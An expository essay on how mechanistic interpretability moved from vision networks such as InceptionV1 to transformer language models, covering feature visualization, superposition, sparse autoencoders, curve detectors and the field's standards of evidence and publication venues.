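# How interpretability's standards of evidence changed between vision networks and language models

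## Image networks, language models and the tools used to look inside them

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture, but training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes, and nobody knows in advance what computation will result. One line of interpretability work tries to recover that computation piece by piece, much as a programmer reverse engineers a compiled program. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews this work and relates it to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

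Researchers first traced computations inside image classifiers, then moved to language models after 2020. An explanation of a network's internal workings can look convincing and still be wrong, so researchers needed to test their explanations of both kinds of network, and the tests changed with the move.

### An image classifier

Much of the early work studied a single network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced. It takes a color image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a probability for each of 1,000 classes. It has 22 layers with weights and roughly 6.8 million weights in all. It won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet competition (*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*).

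Most of these layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the picture. At each position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and replaces any negative total with zero. This last step is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. The result is an activation. One filter's activations over all positions make up a channel, which is usually what vision researchers mean by a neuron; "unit" can refer to either. The layer mixed4e, or 4e for short, has 832 channels at 14 by 14 positions, so a single photograph produces 163,072 activations there. One of those channels is called 4e:55.

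Each filter spans the channels of the previous layer, so each weight links one earlier unit to one later unit at one relative position. A positive weight means the earlier unit excites the later one.

### A transformer language model

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Nearly all large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in a way that suits interpretability. An embedding first turns each token into a vector. This vector runs through the whole model as the "residual stream", and every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. The layers between them, called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, process each position separately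 and typically have four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At the end, an unembedding converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

An MLP neuron resembles a unit of InceptionV1 in that a non-linear function acts on it individually, which gives researchers some reason to study it individually. There is no similar reason to study a single number in the residual stream, such as the 300th, because one could rotate the entire stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers can also change an image gradually, because pixel values vary smoothly, but they can't do the same with text, because tokens come from a fixed list with nothing in between.

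### The three claims of "Zoom In"

Later work on language models inherited its research program from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about InceptionV1. *Zoom In* made three claims, about features, circuits and universality, and labeled all of them speculative.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" makes three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can study and understand them rigorously. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. It sometimes contains only one neuron, such as one that responds to curves (a later section covers the evidence for curve neurons). The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which are subgraphs that carry out a computation and that people can also study rigorously. One example is a circuit that recognizes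 dog heads over several layers. One set of neurons responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, each set inhibits the other, and a neuron in a later layer responds to heads facing either way. The third claim, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

The universality claim had the weakest support. Olah and colleagues called their own evidence anecdotal because they had found only a couple of low-level features that recurred in several vision architectures. Bereska and Gavves later distinguished a weak version of the claim, in which models converge on solutions that follow common principles but vary in their particular features and circuits, from a strong version, in which the same core features and circuits appear everywhere. The studies they reviewed supported only the weak version.

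When *Zoom In* was published, some researchers wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods, and others wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues instead proposed studying a network more as a biologist studies an organism, by making small factual claims that could turn out false. They argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

### Feature visualization

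To learn what a unit responds to, one can search a collection of photographs for those that activate it most. Feature visualization builds an image instead. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, adapting a 2009 method by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues, wrote down the procedure for a classifier's class scores. With a unit's activation in place of the class score it reads:

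$$I^{*} = \arg\max_{I}\; a_u(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

Here $I$ is the image, $a_u(I)$ is the activation of unit $u$ on that image, $\lVert I \rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on extreme pixel values. The search begins with a blank or random image. It computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the objective, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the objective, and repeats. Training a network uses the same method, but adjusts the weights instead of the pixels.

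The method's appeal is that whatever appears in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, whereas photographs that activate a unit may share a background or a color by coincidence.

The penalty, or regularizer, always partly determines what a feature visualization looks like. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that optimization without constraints mostly yields noise, fine-grained patterns that activate the unit strongly but do not occur in real life. To suppress these patterns, they randomly shifted, rescaled and rotated the image before each of 2,560 steps, so that only patterns robust to small changes survived. They also changed the coordinates in which the optimizer worked. Stronger constraints, such as a second network that generates realistic images, produce better-looking images, but then nobody can tell which parts came from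 the unit and which from the generator.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

Some units respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several visualizations of unit 4e:55 together, rewarding differences between them, and got cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* describes the same unit as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The visualizations contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so the unit is not responding to some subtle property that these share. Such units, called polysemantic, make circuits hard to read, because if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

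The problem is worse in language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that neurons with one clear meaning seem rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that even a small model had a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

InceptionV1 offers a clue to why this happens. Layer mixed4c has a unit for cars, which combines wheels at the bottom of its field of view with windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several units that mainly respond to other things, particularly dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs in mixed4c, so the mixing cannot be a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and explained it by geometry. A space with *n* dimensions has room for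 only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, a later layer can still recover which one was present, and the network does not need a separate unit for cars.

That was an interpretation of one case, but Elhage and colleagues produced the effect on purpose, in tiny networks that had to compress a list of made-up features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on how often the features occurred. When all five were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was rare, it stored more than two by letting their directions overlap. Overlap causes interference, in which one feature produces faint signals of others, but rare features seldom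 occur together and a ReLU can remove the faint signals. Elhage and colleagues left open how far this carries over to full-sized networks.

A unit can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study how superposition also affects the weights between features. They regard this effect as a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single examples to circuits that hold for a model in general.

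### Sparse autoencoders

If features outnumber units, no amount of staring at units will separate them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to do so by rewriting the first network's activations in terms of a longer list of directions, only a few of which are in use at any time. Two papers brought the method to wide notice for language models in the autumn of 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity*. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder, the decoder and the training loss are:

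$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the learned directions, which together form the dictionary. Each direction with its activation $z_i$ is a latent. The first term of the loss penalizes a poor reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The second penalizes the sum of the latent activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents in the run they examined most closely, and into as many as 131,072 in others. They and many others call latents "features", which blurs the difference between what the SAE has learned and what the original network represents. Whether the network represents a feature matching a given latent has to be tested.

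For example, suppose the activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: dog (1, 0), car (−0.6, 0.8) and boat (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose also that the biases are zero, the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder, and λ = 0.1. If the activation is (−1.2, 1.6), neither number means much alone. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and gets −1.2 for dog, 2 for car and −0.56 for boat. The ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, which leaves only car, at strength 2. The decoder returns 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, 1.6). This matches the activation exactly, so the loss is just the sparsity term, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

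Dog at 1.2, car at 3 and boat at 1 also add up to (−1.2, 1.6), but the latent activations then total 5.2 and the loss is 0.52. The sparsity term therefore selects the simpler description. It also makes an SAE underestimate how strongly its latents are active. In this example, lowering car from 2 to 1.95 would reduce the loss slightly further, to 0.1975.

When dog and car are both present at strength 2, the activation is (0.8, 1.6), and the encoder returns 0.8 for dog, 0.8 for car and 0 for boat. The right two latents are active, but their strengths should be 2, and the reconstruction, (0.32, 0.64), is much smaller than the activation. Interference causes this error too, which is why the method depends on features being rare.

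Later SAE designs mostly change how they enforce sparsity. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) list several, including TopK SAEs, which keep only the K largest latent activations, and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent. The paper is about image encoders, so a tool that became popular on language models is now used in vision as well.

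### Four questions to ask of an explanation

The same four questions help readers decide how much to believe an explanation of a unit, a latent or a circuit, in either an image network or a language model.

A feature visualization, or a gallery of the photographs that activate a unit most, shows only the unit's strongest activations, so it can't establish whether a label fits the weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues checked both for a latent that seemed to represent Arabic script. When its activation was above 5, the token was in Arabic script 98% of the time, compared with 25% when the latent was barely active. They argue that strong activations matter most because they affect the output more, but the label fits them better than weak ones.

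A causal explanation of a unit has to establish two links: that the stated property makes the unit activate, and that the unit's activation affects what the network does. Feature visualization gives evidence only about the first. To test the second, researchers intervene on the network. Ablation removes or zeroes part of it, while activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. SAEs badly need this test because their training loss depends only on the activations, so a latent could describe a regularity in the data that the model never uses. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens.

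People are good at finding patterns, even in noise, so interpretability findings should be compared with a random control. In InceptionV1, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than single units did. A direction that looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence until someone has counted how many random ones look just as meaningful. The same problem arises with large dictionaries, because with enough latents some will match any given concept by chance. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by running their matching procedure on an untrained SAE with random weights and subtracting the score it gets.

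A network trained on real data comes with no official list of features to check results against, and Bereska and Gavves name this as a main difficulty in judging sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Researchers can get a known answer by working with toy models, whose features they made up themselves, or by controlling the input. Klotz and colleagues constructed pairs of bird pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a belly that changes from solid to striped, and checked whether the latents matched to stripes switched on. Their method establishes what changed in the picture but leaves open how the network represents the change.

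## How researchers and publication venues moved from vision to language

Interpretability researchers developed many of their early tools on image networks. Around 2021, some of them turned to language models, which another group had already studied for years with its own tests. The researchers who made this switch also moved from publishing in an online journal to publishing on laboratory websites and forums, and later at conferences.

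### From activation maximization to language-model dictionaries

In 2009 Dumitru Erhan and three co-authors published a University of Montreal report on activation maximization, the method that became feature visualization. Simonyan and colleagues adapted it to ImageNet classifiers in 2013. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in the same period Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus examined AlexNet, an earlier image classifier, and found that its first layers responded to edges and its later layers to more complex patterns. In 2015 Google's DeepDream altered photographs to strengthen the patterns a network detected in them. Olah and colleagues credit its pictures with much of the excitement about the inside of networks.

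Chris Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights in 2018. *Zoom In* appeared on March 10, 2020, in Distill, an online machine learning journal. It opened the Circuits thread, a series that had nine articles by April 2021. Distill presented the thread as a group effort to go through the vision network InceptionV1's neurons, of which there are about 10,000, one at a time.

The language-model series began on December 22, 2021, when the AI company Anthropic posted *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on its own website. Anthropic followed it in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* with toy models of superposition in September 2022, a dictionary for a one-layer transformer in October 2023, and a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) lists eleven milestones in the field from 2020 to 2023,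 of which only *Zoom In* is about an image network.

Some researchers have since returned to images with the newer methods. In 2025, CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, hosted a workshop called Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision. One of its papers, cited in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), is about using sparse autoencoders to steer the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The CLIP paper was in a non-proceedings track, so it isn't part of the conference's formal record. *Prisma* (2025) presents a toolkit for the same kind of work and describes it as the only open-source one made specifically for vision. Language researchers already had several, including TransformerLens and SAELens.

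The return to vision is still partial. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the use of SAEs on vision models as limited. Two of the projects it classifies, PatchSAE and USAE, interpret a latent by retrieving the dataset images that activate it most, which is how early vision researchers studied units.

### Why the work moved

The best-documented reason is the one Elhage and colleagues gave at the time. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 were coming into wide use. Larger models had more room for unexpected and sometimes harmful behavior, and people were still discovering abilities in them years after training. Reverse engineering might explain known safety problems and help anticipate those of models not yet built. The Circuits thread had attempted to reverse engineer vision models, and Elhage and colleagues knew of no comparable project for transformers.

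Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", write that GPT-3 and its successors drew many researchers to language, and that some newcomers came from outside machine learning because they feared that language models threatened human survival. Not long before, most machine learning research had been about images. At ICML 2020, a general machine learning conference, over three times as many papers cited CVPR, a computer vision conference, as cited any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main body for language research.

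Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, link the shift to how people train models. A classifier learns one task from labeled examples, so researchers naturally ask why it gave a particular output. A language model learns from a huge amount of unlabeled text and can then do many tasks, so researchers ask what it has learned. This explanation is plausible, but Davies and Khakzar offered it after the shift had happened.

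*Zoom In* lists six authors, all affiliated with OpenAI. *A Mathematical Framework*, which Olah led and Anthropic published, lists 25, and he is the only one who worked on both papers as an author. At least four of his coauthors on the later paper (Dario Amodei, Amanda Askell, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish) appear in the acknowledgments of *Zoom In*. It's reasonable to infer that this group carried the circuits approach to language models, though neither paper cites a change of employer as a reason for the change of subject.

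The end of Distill is a less likely cause. The journal stopped taking submissions on July 2, 2021, nearly three months after the last article in the Circuits thread, and it allowed existing threads to continue (Distill, 2021).

Language models were harder to study with the tools at hand, so convenience can't explain the move either. Feature visualization changes an image in small steps, which doesn't work for text because words are discrete. Poerner, Roth and Schütze tried to get around this in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018), two years before *Zoom In*. They distrusted the obvious substitute, searching existing text for whatever activates a neuron most, because it covers only inputs that already exist and so might mislead.

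*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) tried another adaptation on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The method measures how close an optimized vector comes to real words, because a vector that falls between words can't be read as text, whereas any vector can be displayed as a picture. Single neurons did not seem to encode words, but well-chosen groups of neurons produced vectors that resembled words.

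As late as 2024, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar wrote in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that nobody had successfully applied feature visualization to language models. Their method edits a prompt and keeps the versions that best balance activating a chosen feature against reading as fluent text. The fluency requirement constrains the result much as a regularizer does for images, and it raises the same worry about how much of the result comes from the constraint.

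Neurons were also harder to interpret in language models. Elhage and colleagues could rarely form a hypothesis about what an MLP neuron represented, except about 5% of the way through a model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They had expected better, because the activation function in MLP layers should encourage each neuron to carry its own feature. Because of this difficulty, they studied models with at most two layers and no MLP layers. They called leaving out MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights, a major weakness of their work.

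Researchers who moved to language models also lost a visual aid. The weights between two curve units in InceptionV1 form a five-by-five grid in which a person can see the curve. Without the grid, those weights would be 25 separate numbers.

*A Distributional View* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that explanations can be much harder to validate in vision because images are continuous and high-dimensional, whereas text consists of discrete tokens that people made. Both points can be true, because continuity makes it easy to search for an input that activates a unit but leaves researchers without a ready-made list of parts for describing what they find.

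### Benchmarks, user studies or natural science

*Zoom In* also discussed how to judge interpretability research. Olah and colleagues compared the field to what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a "pre-paradigmatic" science, one whose members have not agreed on what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate results. The two common proposals for evaluation were benchmarks from deep learning, which score every method on shared tests, and user studies from human-computer interaction.

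Olah and colleagues thought that researchers had increasingly come to judge methods by whether they are useful, but they wanted to know whether a method's statements about a network are true. They took their standard from natural science, where claims should be falsifiable. They suspected that few people worked this way because it's so hard to say anything both interesting and reliably true about a network as a whole, so they made claims about circuits instead. A claim about a dozen connected features is small enough to check by editing the weights, and for the smallest circuits it becomes a mathematical question. Such claims cover far less than anyone wants to know about a model's behavior, but Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, statements about behavior could be broken down into statements about circuits.

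The essay did not fully meet this standard. Olah and colleagues left the weight-editing test of the dog-head circuit to a future article, though they had more evidence for the curve units, which the next section covers. They also answered the complaint that their work was too qualitative by pointing to Robert Hooke, whose drawings of cells changed biology with little measurement. This is a fair reply to the claim that qualitative findings can't matter, but it doesn't help readers tell good findings from bad ones.

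In practice, "natural science" largely meant neuroscience. Olah and colleagues took several of their tests from research on animal vision and believed that their evidence met that field's standards. Neuroscientists also criticized them directly. In 2019, for example, Brian Wandell faulted them for not using tuning curves, which are graphs of how a neuron's response varies with one property of the stimulus.

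Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, goes further and argues that the field never lacked a paradigm, because it inherited nearly all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of neural networks as models of the mind. In what he calls the first wave, from about 2012 to 2021, many deep learning researchers doubted that networks contained understandable structure, so documenting some was a contribution. In the second wave, from 2022, researchers documented structure in SAE latents, published fixes for SAE flaws such as the tendency to underestimate activations, and tried SAEs on practical tasks.

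If Sharkey is right, the field also inherited a weakness. He says that in both neuroscience and interpretability, showing that a neuron *appears* to be involved in something interesting can count as a contribution. This is a much lower bar than the falsifiable predictions *Zoom In* asked for. He calls his own post vague and accepts that the field may well look pre-paradigmatic to someone who sees it as a branch of machine learning.

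### The researchers who were already there

Research on language software, known by the older name natural language processing (NLP), had its own interpretability community. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace this community to about 2016, when researchers were analyzing how recurrent networks, the predecessors of transformers, handled grammar. Barez and colleagues note that in 2015 Andrej Karpathy and co-authors had already found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. The community's main workshop, BlackboxNLP, first met in 2018, and the ACL conference added an interpretability track in 2020, the same year *Zoom In* was published.

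These researchers studied single neurons, the attention patterns of transformers and the geometry of word vectors. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a property such as part of speech from a network's activations. Each method led to an argument about evidence. Critics of word vectors pointed out that some of the vectors' interesting properties were unrelated to how models behaved. Critics of attention patterns disputed whether the patterns explained a model's output at all, and critics of probes demanded proper baselines, which a later section describes.

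The history of activation patching is the clearest sign that today's standards did not come only from vision research. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a co-author of *A Mathematical Framework*, credited the technique to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models. But according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Jesse Vig's team and Atticus Geiger's team had each already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

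When researchers from the circuits tradition began submitting to academic conferences, several NLP researchers complained that they were rediscovering old results. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant work. Saphra and Wiegreffe document the dispute mostly with social media posts, so it's hard to say how common this was. It was not universal, since *A Mathematical Framework* discusses earlier studies of attention heads, refers readers to a review of research on BERT, and says that most of its mathematical observations are not new.

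Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that circuit research brought something new. They call the mechanistic approach novel and crucial in vision, where interpretability had mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an output. In language, they single out induction heads, a mechanism that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a model has read "A B A B A" and should predict B. An attention head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the positions holding B also record that A came before. At the final A, a head in a later layer attends to the positions that record a preceding A, which are the Bs, and raises the score for B.

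Earlier studies had described individual heads that behaved predictably, whereas Elhage and colleagues explained how two heads work together. They tested their explanation on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places, even though the model couldn't rely on its knowledge of ordinary text. However, Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that some researchers now reserve "mechanistic" for complete explanations from input to output, and induction heads are only one component of such an explanation.

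The two groups have since grown closer. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the dispute pushed both to re-examine and combine their methods. Saphra co-authored the survey by Barez and colleagues, which covers both groups in a single history.

### Review in journals, lab threads and forums

Distill's peer review was unusually open. An editor screened each submission and then brought in outside reviewers. Distill ran the process through the issue tracker on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and made the reviews public when it published the article (Distill, 2018). Readers could raise problems afterward, and Distill could display serious ones in the article's margin if the author did not address them.

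Distill handled the Circuits thread differently from its ordinary articles. Authors already in the thread decided which new articles to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. Distill told readers to treat the thread's articles as early, exploratory research and invited critical commentary from experts in neighboring fields. The journal's ordinary rules are therefore a poor guide to how much scrutiny the best-known vision work received.

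Distill closed partly because its volunteers were burned out. Editors had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, helping authors whose work they might then have to reject. Critics also objected that the journal published too many articles by its own editors. The closing statement, which Olah and his *Zoom In* co-author Nick Cammarata helped to draft, questioned how well peer review catches errors. Distill had found that reviewers worked far harder on papers they thought really mattered, and it expected that most research would eventually be self-published after informal review by colleagues.

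Anthropic's thread started less than six months later and fits that description. The team decides for itself what to post, and some articles carry comments or replications by outsiders. It has also corrected itself in public. After publishing *A Mathematical Framework*, the team learned of a bug in its code for measuring how strongly one attention head feeds into another. The measure is a Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, taken over a product of several matrices. To save time, the code changed the order of multiplication. That is safe for some quantities, such as the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), but not for this one. With

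$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

both *AB* and *BA* have a trace of 0, but the norm of *AB* is 0 and the norm of *BA* is 1. The bug affected one diagram. The corrected version showed more interaction between heads than the original, including two induction heads that also relied on a head attending to the last several tokens. The explanation of induction heads survived. A journal's reviewers might well have missed the bug too, since it was in a software library and not in the text.

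Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most research in the circuits tradition appeared on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, or circulated in chat groups and invitation-only workshops. Some people opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. On forums, readers review posts by commenting, sometimes sharply. For example, Adam Shai commented on Sharkey's post promoting a method called parameter decomposition. He replaced "parameter" with "activation" in a key passage to show that the same argument would support an approach that nobody considers new. Sharkey replied at length and conceded a smaller point. But forum authors don't have to satisfy anyone before posting, and a post gets this kind of attention only if the right person happens to read it.

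Research posted on forums was also easy to miss, and many NLP researchers did not know it existed. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" in April 2025, they found only 24 papers, partly because such databases leave out blogs and forums.

More of the work now goes through formal review. For example, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Researchers from the circuits tradition have mostly chosen general machine learning venues over specialist NLP ones, where reviewers would be most likely to recognize a rediscovery.

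There is little evidence that venue affected rigor, since none of these accounts compares how often claims from each kind of venue later failed. Belinkov complained partly that the paper had overlooked better baselines, which suggests that isolation from informed critics did some harm. But probing research developed in peer-reviewed venues and, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount, still went through a period without proper baselines. Barez and colleagues consider formal publication informative enough to color-code representative citations by it. They also cite several papers from 2026 in which researchers still ask the field for falsifiable and reproducible claims.

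## Close study of single units and features

The most thorough study of single units from the vision period was of ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each unit responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and their colleagues expected to understand these units in a week but spent months on them.

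"Curve Detectors" focuses on curves because researchers disagreed about what units represent. Most accepted that early units respond to edges, but many doubted that later ones respond to ears or cars, and curves fell between the two. Curves are also easy to draw, and mixed3b, the layer containing the curve detectors, is close enough to the input that every connection can be followed back to the pixels.

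Cammarata's team distinguished four things that "this unit detects curves" can mean: curves themselves activate the unit, rather than something that often accompanies them; the unit responds to curves of many sizes, colors and textures; it has no second, unrelated function; and the units together cover every orientation. It's easy to mistake another unit for a curve detector. For example, many of the photographs that activate unit 3b:379 most strongly show clocks.

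### The seven arguments

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that some units in a vision network detect curves. None of the arguments is specific to curves, so researchers can apply them to other features.

| Argument | Evidence | Alternative it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Images optimized to activate the units reliably contain curves | Something else in photographs of curves activates the units |
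| Dataset examples | Photographs that activate a unit strongly contain curves at its orientation, and weaker activations go with flatter or misaligned curves | The optimized images have no bearing on ordinary pictures |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves activate a unit only near its orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly | The unit responds to any edge or corner, or to an object that happens to be round |
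| Joint tuning | Rotating a photograph gradually silences one unit and activates the next | The units respond to unrelated things that look similar |
| Implementation | The weights from earlier layers spell out a way to detect curves | The response to curves is a side effect of some other computation |
| Use | Later units for circles, spirals and 3D curvature take input from the curve units | The network uses the units for something else |
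| Handwritten circuit | Weights that a person set by hand produce similar responses | The researchers' account leaves out something essential |

The implementation argument rests on a simple pattern in the weights. An early curve unit excites a mixed3b unit of similar orientation at every point along the mixed3b unit's preferred curve, because each short stretch of a large curve is slightly curved. An early unit with the opposite orientation inhibits the mixed3b unit at the same points. When an early unit's orientation differs slightly from the mixed3b unit's, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that better matches the early unit.

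The evidence about how the network uses these units is weaker, because the weights show which later units receive the signal but not how much the final classification depends on it. Olah and colleagues accepted that the seven arguments together can't rule out that the units also respond to a second kind of stimulus, and concluded only that any such stimulus must be rare or activate the units weakly. Feature visualization also proved less helpful to people than its inventors had hoped, as the next section describes.

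### Unit 3b:379

Unit 3b:379 activates in about 11% of cases, and strong activations are far rarer than weak ones. Cammarata's team therefore sampled photographs from across the unit's full range of values, including negative values before the ReLU. The strongest activations came from clear curves at the right orientation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees from the right orientation.

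To check that the unit was not responding to clocks, the team split its activation into contributions from the previous layer. They multiplied each activation in that layer by its weight to get its share of the unit's value before the ReLU. They then used feature visualization to turn these shares into a picture for each photograph. The pictures traced the curves in the photographs, which is good evidence that the curves caused the response.

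Cammarata also labeled more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the unit's activations. He took the same number of photographs from each range of activation and sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves at an opposing orientation. The labels corresponded closely to the activations, and the photographs that activated the unit strongly tended to show clear curves.

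The result looks worse given how rare strong activations are. The unit responds weakly or not at all to so many images that most of those he would label as curves are among them. For this reason, and because labeling errors would dominate the result, the team did not publish a precision-recall curve, which would have shown what share of all curves the unit responds to.

Instead, they weighted each activation by its size, on the grounds that larger activations have more influence on later layers. If $p(a)$ is the probability density of activation $a$, the expected activation is

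$$\mathbb{E}[a]=\int a\,p(a)\,da$$

and $a\,p(a)$ is the contribution of activations of size $a$. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on ninety photographs and 30 on ten. The ten strong cases are a tenth of the photographs, but they contribute 300 of the total of 390, or 77%. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the expected activation of 3b:379.

The other 45% comes from images in which Cammarata saw no suitable curve. His team attributed this to labeling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. He had started to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, and pictures of the unit's inputs revealed faint curves he had missed. This explanation is plausible, but the blind labels were useful because they did not depend on the unit, and correcting them with pictures of the unit's inputs removes that independence.

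Drawings gave cleaner results because the team could set the orientation and radius exactly. Some simple drawn curves raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and color made little difference. The team also drew angles to test whether any shape with the right orientation would activate the units as strongly as a curve. Angles activated them less, and the response grew as the team rounded off the corner.

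The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes shifted the unit's activation by several standard deviations. The description "it detects curves" doesn't predict these jumps, so it is an incomplete account of the unit.

### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) gave their explanation a harder test by building curve units from scratch. Olah's conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020) describes a small Python program that set the weights for hundreds of units over five layers. The first units are Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at one angle. These combine into rough line detectors, which feed into units for lines and early curves, and those combine into the final curve units.

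Neel Nanda's list of open problems, *200 COP in MI*, gives the circuit's size as around 50,000 parameters. Much of it consists of rotated copies of the same few patterns, which reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

The handmade curve units approximate the originals' responses to drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations, but they are less robust to color and texture. Nanda writes that inserting them into InceptionV1 "(mostly)" recovered the original performance, but he gives no figure. His list of open problems includes hand-coding curve units that handle color and measuring how much performance they recover. The plots of responses to drawn curves are therefore better evidence that the units match the originals than his remark about performance.

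In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, a philosophical analysis of this kind of research, Rabiza (2024) takes the rebuilt circuit as a sign that the researchers had correctly identified the original's parts and organization. The rebuilt circuit is strong evidence because nobody can turn a vague explanation into working weights. But different weights can produce the same responses, and the original circuit has many small weights whose role nobody has explained. The handmade version shows that a network can detect drawn curves without these small weights, but InceptionV1 may still use them.

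### Beyond curves

One author of the study did all the labeling, so nobody knows how closely a second person would have agreed with him. The subject was also an easy one, because neuroscientists had already found curve-selective cells in animals and anyone might guess that an image classifier would develop something similar.

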